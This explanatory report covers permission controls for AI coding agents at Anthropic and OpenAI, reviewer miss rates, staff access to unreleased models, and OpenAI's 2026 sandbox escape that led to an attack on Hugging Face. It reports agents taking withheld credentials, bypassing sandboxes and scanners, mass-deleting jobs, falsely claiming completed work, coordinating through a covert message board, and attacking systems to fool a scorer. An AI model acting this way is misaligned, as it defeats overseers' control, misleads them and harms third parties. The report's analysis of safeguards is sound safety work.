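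Much of the difficulty is in deciding what the user has authorised, because an action can serve the user's goal and still go beyond what the user permitted. Suppose a programmer tells the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a project's version history). The agent lists the branches on the team's shared server and tries to delete them. The classifier is supposed to block this, because the programmer may have meant only the copies on her own computer and the deletion would be irreversible.

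By default, the classifier trusts the project folder and the online copies of the project that were set up when the session began. Under Anthropic's published rules, it should block sending sensitive data to outsiders, changing live services, and mass-deleting cloud storage. It should allow read-only web requests and using a password with the service it belongs to. A user can add limits in conversation, such as "don't push", which the classifier treats as reasons to block but does not store as rules. Claude Code can remove the message that set a limit when it condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for any limit that must hold.

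After a block, the agent usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to manual prompts. In Anthropic's original design, an unattended run ended at that point because nobody was there to answer. The September documentation describes a looser rule, under which the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working.

OpenAI's reviewer is another Codex agent that sorts requests by risk. Under OpenAI's policy, low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed, high-risk ones need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the reviewer refuses critical ones. If the review fails, the action does not run. Anthropic's reviewer also blocks an action when its server returns no verdict.

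### How often the reviewers make mistakes

Both companies have published the share of dangerous actions that their reviewers failed to stop.

| Reviewer and test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Claude Code: 52 real actions by overeager agents | 17% |
| Claude Code: 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code: 1,053 dangerous commands also shown to people | 11% |
| Claude Code: attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
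| Codex: artificial cases of overeager behaviour | 9.7% |
| Codex: artificial prompt injections in three attack categories | 0.7% |

These figures cannot be used to rank the two products, because each test used different actions. Results can also change greatly depending on which cases are included. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review's miss rate on prompt injections rises from 0.7% to 9.8% when they include categories such as destructive deletion and data tampering. They argue that most of the extra misses were not serious enough to block.

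The 52 real actions are the closest to everyday risk. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it later. In these cases, the agent was trying to help but went further than the user had authorised. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not clearly authorise overwriting the shared version history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

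The process also blocks some harmless actions. In 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%, or about 40. The second stage made the product usable but let more dangerous actions through, raising the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7% on the artificial attempts to send data out.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how the reviewer reduces human effort with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without approval. The reviewer handled the other 720, approving 713 and refusing 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped for the user. A person would therefore face 3 interruptions instead of 720. The approval rate of about 99% shows that the reviewer rarely blocks the agent, but it isn't evidence of safety,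 because a reviewer that approved everything would have a 100% approval rate.

### Is a reviewer safer than a distracted person?

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic's research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not which behaviour it measured. They refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

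Only six commands that a person refused got past the classifier. If a person and the classifier had both checked every command, they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, and 110 would still have gone through. So this kind of human approval adds almost nothing to the automated review.

The result may not fully apply to ordinary work. The testers were not handling their own code, so they had less to lose than a programmer protecting her company's database, but people who know they are in a study may also be more careful than usual. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the study's result but is weaker evidence, because users chose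 their own mode, possibly according to the task, and because a model graded the harm.

Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode against prompt injection. The firm tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks off. Nearly all of the resistance came from the models, so the test could show very little about what the reviewer added. The attacks were also tuned against an older model, and a persistent attacker can adapt. On a different test, Anthropic found that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt but 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts.

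In the Trajectory Labs tests, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access. Auto-review seems to have made a larger difference there because the underlying model was easier to trick. For the comparison, the testers built their own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards in both companies' browser products. OpenAI had also updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

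The main objection is that a reviewer only makes a harmful action less likely, whereas a sandbox can make it impossible. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that Auto-review trades the certainty of traditional security systems for flexibility. Their testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues also warn against relying on it to stop a model that is hiding its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

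Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that it missed 11% of dangerous commands. He doubts any version could catch an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a helper program before running the tests, and the helper steals all the data it can reach. The command looks like routine setup. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, and would rather give agents no access to data or tools that could cause harm if misused.

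How much this objection matters depends on what the reviewer replaces. In Codex, it replaces the person who reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox, and the sandbox stays in place. In Claude Code, it replaced permission prompts. The sandbox there was never on by default, so most users had no firm boundary to lose, and the reviewer did not give them one. Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who approved each action carefully. Anthropic still recommends human review for changes to important live systems.

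Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and 100 of them are dangerous. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, distracted people would let about 86 through and the classifier about 11. Auto mode also encourages people to run agents for longer, but the agents would have to take nearly eight times as many actions before the classifier let through as many dangerous ones as distracted people would have. Eleven dangerous commands a day is still too many if one of them could destroy a database. A sandbox that blocked the connection to the database would prevent that even if the person or classifier approved the command, and Claude Code can use a sandbox and auto mode together.

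### Who can widen access?

An individual user can easily widen access. In Claude Code, one keyboard shortcut switches between permission modes. When a sandboxed command tries to contact a new site in manual mode, the user can allow it for the session or choose "don't ask again", which saves the permission for later sessions. Rules that approve a command in advance can allow more than the user intended. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule allowing a command also lets it run again outside the sandbox without a prompt. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, such as one allowing every Python command, because they would let the agent bypass the mode's classifier.

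Both coding agents also have a launch option that removes most checks. Claude Code's, named "dangerously skip permissions", turns off the classifier and nearly all prompts, but rules that block specific actions still apply. An active sandbox stays on, but commands can reach unlisted sites and run again outside the sandbox without approval, unless stricter settings prevent this. Anthropic tells people to use the option only in an isolated environment without internet access. The program shows a warning the first time, and on Mac and Linux it won't start in this mode with full administrator rights unless it detects a sandbox. It doesn't otherwise check that the environment is isolated. Codex's equivalent, nicknamed "yolo", removes both the sandbox and the approvals, and switches web search from stored pages to live ones.

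Administrators can prevent much of this through managed settings, which an employer installs and employees cannot override. According to Anthropic, administrators can disable both auto mode and the option that skips checks. They can also require the sandbox, stop Claude Code from starting without it, and prevent it from retrying commands outside the sandbox. But many settings are lists that employees can add to unless an administrator locks them. Anthropic provides a lock for the list of permitted sites but not for the list of commands that run outside the sandbox, so administrators who require the sandbox cannot fully stop employees from exempting commands. Anthropic says administrators can also widen access by configuring the classifier to trust particular code repositories and web domains.

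OpenAI similarly lets administrators restrict which Codex sandbox modes employees may use and who may review requests. OpenAI's own configuration allows read-only access and writing to the project folder, but not full access.

Clinton explains that Cowork can access a company's other software only after an administrator enables a connector, a link to a service such as email, and an employee then authorises it for her own account. On the Enterprise plan the administrator can also remove individual actions, for example letting the agent draft messages but not send them. A single switch turns off connectors for everyone, including in sessions already under way. Administrators can receive a live record of the agent's tool calls, but as of July 2026 Cowork's activity did not appear in Anthropic's formal audit logs.

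A project downloaded from a stranger should not be able to widen access at all, but between mid-2025 and January 2026 outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that made this possible. In the simplest case, Anthropic explains, Claude Code read a project's settings before asking the user whether she trusted the folder, so an attacker could put a command in those settings that would run as soon as she opened the project. Claude Code now waits for her answer. A project's settings also cannot start a session in auto mode or with checks skipped. The agent could also grant itself permissions by editing the settings, so the sandbox blocks commands from changing those files.

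The developer can also change access for every customer at once. Anthropic can turn auto mode off from its servers, and new sessions then start in manual mode. It made auto mode the default the same way. Users who had already chosen another mode kept it, though some received a one-time invitation to switch. For users who had never chosen a mode, a classifier began approving actions they had previously approved themselves, and they saw a notice the first time this happened.

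## How is access widened for a developer's own staff?

A developer's employees usually get a new model before customers do, and they often connect it to more systems. A customer's coding agent may work on a single project, while an employee's agent may work with the code that trains the next model, the clusters (large groups of linked computers) that run it, and the credentials for both. Many of the controls are the same as for customers, such as sandboxes and automated reviewers, but a company that sets limits for its own staff also benefits from loosening them.

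### Why staff come first

According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company normally gives its frontier models to staff before customers, as it did with Claude Opus 4.6. Employees used the model for research, model training, security and safeguards, and in some cases it ran without a human operator.

Staff use of a model gives the developer evidence from real work while the model is still easy to withdraw. It also speeds up the developer's own research. Anthropic said AI assistance had made its internal AI research significantly faster, according to a Benzinga story, republished by Webull, on the company's August 2026 Risk Report.

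Developers keep some models for their own staff. In August, Anthropic had no plan to release a model it called "Model 2", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Anthropic considered Model 2 somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which the company offered only to selected customers. On CoBench, a test of whether a model can find the causes of problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully replace its research staff.

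A review tied to public release would never examine a model that a developer runs only internally. Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports do consider such models, but employees can do a lot with a model between reports. Any check on a particular model therefore has to happen before or while staff use it.

### From unthinkable to routine

In May 2025, Anthropic would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. A year later, Anthropic described that level of access as routine and said it made its developers more productive. The company said it had widened access because training and safeguards had steadily made failures less likely.

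The possible damage rose over the same period, so expected harm fell only if the failure rate dropped faster than the possible damage grew. Anthropic gives no figures for its own services, so outsiders cannot check whether expected harm fell.

Anthropic also describes a gradual trend and does not identify a decision or an approver. Access on this scale can build up through many small grants. For example, one engineer might let an agent restart a service and another might let it edit the service's settings, without anyone deciding whether the agent should be able to take the service down.

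The forum post *claude mythos preview system card* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude Mythos Preview seemed so reliable in early use that staff often gave it more access than they gave earlier models and supervised it less often. Its failures could therefore have worse consequences. Anthropic concluded that the added risk came mostly from the model's greater abilities and the new uses they allowed, because the model looked safer than Opus 4.6 in tests of its inclinations alone.

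### The limits on Anthropic's internal agents

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assesses how Mythos Preview could cause serious harm from inside the company. Staff used the model extensively as an autonomous agent, but it had no permission to manage access controls, so it could not officially grant itself or another agent more access. Anthropic still thought the model had the opportunity to carry out most of the harmful actions the company was worried about, such as planting flaws in code or corrupting the training data of later models. Limits on the model's access were not enough on their own to rule out any of these dangers.

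Anthropic therefore relied on several other controls as well.

| Control | What it does | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox or blocking classifier | Limits what commands can reach, or blocks actions judged dangerous | The most autonomous internal uses |
| Human code review | A person checks a change before it joins the shared code | Some research code and most significant code for model development and infrastructure |
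| Automated code review | A Claude model looks for errors, security flaws and changes that do more than their stated purpose | Mainly infrastructure code |
| Automatic security tests | Check that new code has not broken a rule, such as a ban on traffic between two machines | Infrastructure changes, where appropriate |
| Approval by a second employee | Prevents one person from opening access alone | Model weights and other sensitive resources |

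Code review helps control access because engineers often write network rules and permissions as code. An agent that cannot change a permission directly could still propose a code change that opens a new network route. A human reviewer might miss the new route in a long proposal, so it helps to have a second reviewer compare the proposal's description with its effects, and to run a test that tries the forbidden connection.

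The first row of the table offers a choice between a sandbox and a weaker control, a classifier like the one in auto mode. Anthropic had not tested either against the scenarios in its risk assessment. It expected them to reduce the risk only slightly, and thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of them.

Anthropic was also narrowing some access in the same months. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its security team began a company-wide effort in early April because staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that older access controls were not built for. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access (access that stays open between tasks) to systems holding model weights or customer data. It also set its clusters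 to block all outbound traffic by default.

Under this default-deny rule, someone must deliberately allow each new connection, but Anthropic does not say who may do so. As of the end of August, its published controls for staff agents still included automated review of infrastructure changes, and sandboxes or classifiers for the most autonomous uses.

### A 24-hour check before staff use

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's employees could use a new model as soon as the company judged it ready, based on tests run during training. They could immediately connect early versions to coding agents, including in auto mode. Anthropic added a step for Mythos Preview because the model's abilities grew so much during training. For 24 hours, the company kept the first usable version out of Claude Code and similar internal tools and let only a small group test it, according to the model's system card, which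 reports its test results.

Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen kinds of test in parallel. They ran a large automated audit of the model's behaviour, and repeated it with the model's awareness of being tested suppressed. They measured how well it could evade safeguards and reason without writing its reasoning down, and checked whether it was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. They also gave it a week of real employee requests to coding agents. Security staff tried to get it to steal model weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

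The testers found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own. It refused to help with the thefts, even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks, and it sometimes claimed to have done work it had not done. The team recommended going ahead, and research leadership reviewed the recommendation before Anthropic let staff use the model as an agent.

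This shows at least part of how Anthropic decides on staff access. The reviewers were well placed to understand the evidence, but their own teams stood to gain from using the model. Anthropic calls the exercise a coarse go/no-go check and does not describe a numerical pass mark.

The most worrying behaviour appeared only after ordinary staff use began. An employee asked an early version of the model to prepare code-related material, and it posted the material on a public site against the employee's wishes. When a researcher asked it to end one evaluation job, it ended all similar jobs, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. In several cases it obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including some for messaging services and the system that stores code.

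Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. It changed the training several times in response. It believes the model was taking reckless shortcuts to complete its tasks, not pursuing a hidden goal. It acknowledges that it did not know how much risk the earlier versions posed when it first gave them to staff.

One reason the tests missed so much is that the worst behaviour was rare. Anthropic estimates that early versions broke a rule and tried to hide it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions, or one in 100,000. If the rate were exactly one in 100,000 and the interactions were independent, the chance of seeing at least one case in *n* interactions would be

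1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

With 10,000 test interactions, the chance is a little under 10%. The testers would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance. Even then, the tests would have to resemble real work, and Anthropic found that its automated auditor struggled to imitate very long sessions. The company also recognised that restricting the model to a few testers reduced the risk, but that those testers could not try it in as many situations as the whole staff would.

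Anthropic still thinks the check was worthwhile and intends to repeat it for later models. It plans to rehearse the tests on earlier versions and to run more of them inside the tools its staff use. These changes should make the check more informative, but a one-day test will still provide little evidence about rare failures in work that lasts days.

### How OpenAI paused and restored staff access

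OpenAI stopped staff use of one model after employees saw unwanted behaviour that the company's existing evaluations had not revealed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes the model, which was designed to work without supervision for very long periods. It had already disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI had started with limited, monitored use inside the company, and the unwanted behaviour soon appeared.

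In one internal test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had instructions to post the results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Under the contest's rules, entrants had to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's rules instead, got around the sandbox's restrictions and made a public submission. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

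OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the model's technique, and several used it in their own record-setting entries. The leak seems to have done little harm, but it shows that withdrawing a model's access can prevent further posts without undoing a leak that has already happened.

On another task, the model tried to obtain private solutions submitted by other systems. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model worked around the scanner and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI concluded that approving or blocking one action at a time was not enough for a model that works for days, because steps that each look acceptable can together produce a result nobody would have approved.

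OpenAI paused internal access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as sessions grew longer, so it trained this model to retain them. It built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it if the model appears to be bypassing a limit. The employee then gets an alert, examines the session and can let it continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for employees to inspect what the model had done.

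OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity. This evidence is useful because the cases came from real use, but OpenAI gives no catch rate. It also cautions that the model might not repeat the same action, partly because its behaviour is random and partly because the recreated environments were imperfect. If the model didn't misbehave in a replay, the safeguards could have worked, or the model could have happened to behave differently.

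OpenAI then restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. It had deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious. It has since adjusted the monitor to interrupt people less often, which in OpenAI's view has not weakened the safeguards. Such adjustments can let an agent do more without changing its listed permissions, so a record of who may grant what would be incomplete without them.

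| | Mythos Preview at Anthropic | Long-running model at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Check before staff use | 24 hours of dedicated tests | Existing deployment evaluations |
| First stage | A small testing group | Limited, monitored internal use |
| What staff use revealed | A few dozen significant incidents | New kinds of failure that evaluations had missed |
| Response | Changed the training and added tests | Paused access, then changed training, tests and monitoring |
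| Who decided | Research leadership reviewed the recommendation | Not disclosed |

OpenAI does not say who ordered the pause, how many employees had access, or how long they went without it. It also doesn't describe a standard that the replay tests had to meet before access could return, so outsiders can't tell whether the model came back because the safeguards were good enough or because staff wanted to use it again. OpenAI's November rules require a safety review before internal deployment, which should add a formal checkpoint in later cases.

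OpenAI argues that the episode supports gradual deployment, since no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. Anthropic's experience supports the same conclusion. But in gradual deployment, developers find failures by letting them happen, so it is only safe if the early ones are minor and reversible. Cutting a trial from 1,000 employees to 10 reduces the expected number of failures by a factor of 100, if each employee would have used the model equally. It doesn't reduce the worst failure possible in any one session, because a single agent with a powerful credential can still do all the damage that credential allows. A cautious first stage therefore needs narrow permissions as well as few users.

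### Permissions that agents inherit

An employee can also widen an agent's access by accident. Anthropic disclosed such a case in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started several sub-agents to handle parts of the task and, because of old instructions, used the option that skips permission checks. One of the sub-agents then deleted a large number of jobs, the programs people had queued or running on the cluster.

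Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but could not confirm this. The company has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping the checks.

The instructions may have been reasonable when someone wrote them, perhaps for a weaker model or a less sensitive machine. But they stayed in force after circumstances changed, and the employee who assigned the new task did not need to know about them. As a result, these sub-agents could work unchecked on this cluster without anyone deciding that they should.

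Once the checks were off, the main remaining limit on the sub-agents was the cluster's own permissions. If they had been able to delete only their own jobs, the mistake would have been much less serious. Anthropic's April update mentions two earlier incidents of the same kind, in which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted cluster jobs in bulk. This suggests that agents had broader rights to delete jobs than their tasks required, and a better permission prompt would not have fixed that.

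OpenAI saw a less damaging example in its replay tests. The long-running model needed to reach a command-line tool, so it started a second Codex session with the sandbox and approvals turned off, although the tool did not require this.

These cases suggest that a sub-agent should start with no more access and no fewer checks than the agent that created it, and that adding access or removing checks later should need new approval. The first agent could still divide up its work, but it could not use a sub-agent to get around its own limits. Saved instructions that turn off a check should also expire, so that someone has to reconsider them when the model or the machine changes.

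Anthropic has moved partly in this direction. At the end of August, it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than its standard ones. It had also retired some old infrastructure configurations during its security effort. Both changes mean staff rely less on remembering what an earlier colleague allowed.

### What other developers disclose

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have disclosed much less about staff access. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework extended formal review to some large-scale internal deployments, but it did not specify who grants an employee's agent a particular credential or network connection.

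Google DeepMind and Meta took part, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026). METR, an outside organisation, examined the risks from agents that the four companies used internally. This gave METR some view of their practices, but the public cannot learn from their participation how Google DeepMind or Meta approves access. xAI did not take part.

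*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, examines systems that review agents' activity after the fact. As far as GovAI's researchers knew, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published information about using such systems on their own staff's agents.

Even less is documented about xAI. Mowshowitz recalls its founder, Elon Musk, saying that the company had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety. Neither that remark nor xAI's August 2025 framework specifies who can give an employee's agent access to the company's clusters or take it away.

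## How is network access set for training and testing, and how did it fail at OpenAI in 2026?

An employee usually gives an agent one task at a time and can look at the result. In training and testing, a developer may run tens of thousands of agents at once with nobody monitoring them individually, so it has to set their network access beforehand, in the configuration of the machines they run on. OpenAI described one such system on August 26, 2026, in its technical report on how models under test broke into Hugging Face. The report also shows that, over about two months, staff had several chances to narrow the agents' access or stop them.

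### The research sandbox before July 2026

OpenAI gave each run its own container, where the agent usually had a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. Network access was set separately, so two agents with the same tools could have very different access.

Network and tool access depended on the dataset or the type of work. Some runs had no internet connection or no tools. Others could install packages, but only through internal services such as Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI hosted itself. This kept the containers from contacting public registries and made installation more reliable. Some runs could also read web pages through WebCache, an internal relay with centrally enforced rules.

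OpenAI wanted these controls to prevent unauthorised outbound traffic and visits to prohibited sites, and to show what each model had done on the network. It balanced these aims against usefulness, because some tasks need packages or browsing, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated". The company has not said who chose the rules for a given dataset, or who approved Artifactory's own connection to the internet.

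Closing a connection can create a security problem if tasks still depend on it. On May 8, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that needed files from Google Drive, but it had no internet access. While looking for another way to finish, it tried to attack Artifactory. The attack failed, but the agent found that it could write files there. Four days later, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. OpenAI had not intended to set impossible tasks. The people who set network rules need to know what each task requires, or they may give an agent a reason to look for a way around the rules.

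### One service and one credential

Separate containers were supposed to isolate the runs, but many runs shared an Artifactory service and credential. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that Artifactory does not separate its users' activity, so an agent could see which packages others were fetching. Within days of the first note, other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. The shared credential already let them write files, so they could leave notes without exploiting a security flaw.

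Sharing also meant that one agent's discovery could help the rest. Suppose, as an invented example, that each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way through the service to the internet. If 10,000 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If each run had its own package service, that success would give only one agent internet access. With a shared service and a message board, the agent can post how it got out for all the others to read.

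A shared credential makes it harder to respond to an incident, too. If 1,000 runs use it, the service's records may show a single user, and staff need other evidence to find the run responsible. They also can't revoke the credential without cutting off all 1,000 runs. A separate credential for each run, valid only while the run lasts, would let them cut off one agent with little disruption.

### Warnings in May and June

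On May 26, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet through it. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of unauthorized internet access. OpenAI has not named the team or said whether the team told anyone else, so it is unclear whether somebody decided to let the work continue or whether the people who could have stopped it never heard what the team had seen.

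WebCache failed the same day, in unrelated research work. OpenAI had provided it so that models could get content from the internet, but agents used it to create a repository and a relay program on Hugging Face's site. They did this with Hugging Face credentials they had found, which users had exposed in public. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in.

The team could have asked for Artifactory to be taken offline, or at least disconnected from the internet, while engineers looked for the cause. Some training tasks would have failed for lack of a package and some runs would have been delayed, but OpenAI would have had about two weeks to fix the service before it began training the model that later drove most of the attack. That training began on June 11, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's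 talk at the Black Hat security conference. The new model, which OpenAI described as "highly persistent" and never meant to release, had access to Artifactory and to the notes that earlier models had left there.

This access may have affected what the model learned. OpenAI later found that in one of the training runs that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and some earned rewards after doing so. Fixing Artifactory would have kept the model from training with a ready-made message board and a route to the internet, but it would not have removed all of those rewards, because other training tasks were also flawed.

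OpenAI had a clearer chance to act on June 27, when a security tool detected a scan for open connections inside the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks, and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, counts this among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

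Agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the evening before. The responders probably didn't know this, since OpenAI describes staff finding evidence of it only on July 5. They may also have thought that scanning a network was normal in a hacking test. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI published essentially none of its employees' reasoning, so outsiders can only guess why they let the test run.

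Stopping would have meant losing the unfinished part of the test and spending time to investigate and run it again. If that cost $100,000 and an escape would do $10 million of damage (both figures are invented), stopping would be worthwhile once the chance of an escape passed 1%. The responders had already seen agents use a permitted service to move around the network, so they had good reason to estimate a higher risk. The first confirmed case of agents running their own programs inside Artifactory came on June 29, two days after the advice to continue, and gave the agents lasting control of the service.

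### A repair that left the route open

The agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it crash late on July 4. Responders investigating the next day found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories and add-on programs that could run commands. They concluded that the agents' activity had compromised the service at administrator level. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on July 6. OpenAI also stopped giving new runs the shared credential, blocked the route by which agents had become administrators, and limited the kinds of request agents could send.

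The repair seemed to work at first. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and at 00:06 UTC on July 8, an agent reached a public website.

OpenAI had fixed particular flaws but kept the arrangement that made them dangerous. The agents still shared a complicated service that was connected to the internet. Removing the old credential also did not stop the agents from communicating. METR found that they created the new message board with only the permissions needed to install packages.

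OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant. Yet one team had seen agents using the board in late May, and responders had identified it on June 27. With that information, the leaders might have treated the crash as the work of cooperating agents that would look for another way out. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that when the company resumed, it believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart.

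The main alternative was to delay the tests, perhaps by days or weeks, until engineers had disconnected the package service from the internet and stored the necessary packages in advance. Any task that needed an unforeseen package would then have failed. OpenAI accepted a larger disruption on July 20, when it initially blocked all outbound access from its research containers. It later removed Artifactory from that platform.

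### Eleven days until the tests stopped

On July 9, an agent took control of the virtual machine beneath its container and tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. The agent then reached the internet through Artifactory, a permitted service.

For the next few days, OpenAI's staff did not know they had a decision to make. The monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. More batches of agents started on July 10 and 11, while others were preparing or carrying out the attack. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board by July 13, about 700 of which took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Jackson and Ford (2026) reported in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 95% of the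 agents ran on the unreleased model.

From July 11, the agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on 41 of its production servers. They took more credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Less than 13 hours after first running code on one server, they had administrator-level access across several clusters. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and that it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

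Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Searching the records of OpenAI's research network for unusual traffic to Hugging Face would have taken some staff time and might have revealed the connection earlier. OpenAI has not described any such search, and its security staff may have had no reason to suspect that a test was involved.

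Agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems triggered the alert that led to the shutdown. This attack was separate from the activity that had compromised Hugging Face. A security tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19. At 14:43, agents reached 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool, and they read them before responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. OpenAI later set a 30-minute limit for dismissing a severe alert. That limit would have stopped the tests about two hours before the agents reached the secrets, if OpenAI had classed this alert as severe.

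On the same day, in a separate test, a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage and used it to regain administrator access. Ending an agent's run does not remove what it has left in a shared service, so staff also have to clear the storage and replace any stolen keys.

By July 20, OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym from running. It found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack, which helped OpenAI connect the two investigations. By July 25, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model that led the attack.

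OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI did not restart one large training run until August 28, though some of that delay was due to concerns about its Astra model rather than the earlier decisions. Even so, the pause was probably far more disruptive than ending a single test on June 27 would have been.

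### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. Task for task, an unsolved one was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Part of this difference could arise because an agent that solves its task finishes and has nothing more to discuss. But METR also found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. ExploitGym was meant to have only solvable tasks, but it can be difficult to establish whether an attacker could exploit a particular software flaw. OpenAI also let some agents reason for much longer than its customers can, to measure the most they could do. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message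 board.

Most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding each other, they had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task without solving it, but they believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI says its version of the scorer did not make this check, so continuing did not improve the agents' scores. The people configuring the network could hardly have predicted from the task descriptions that agents would attack for this reason.

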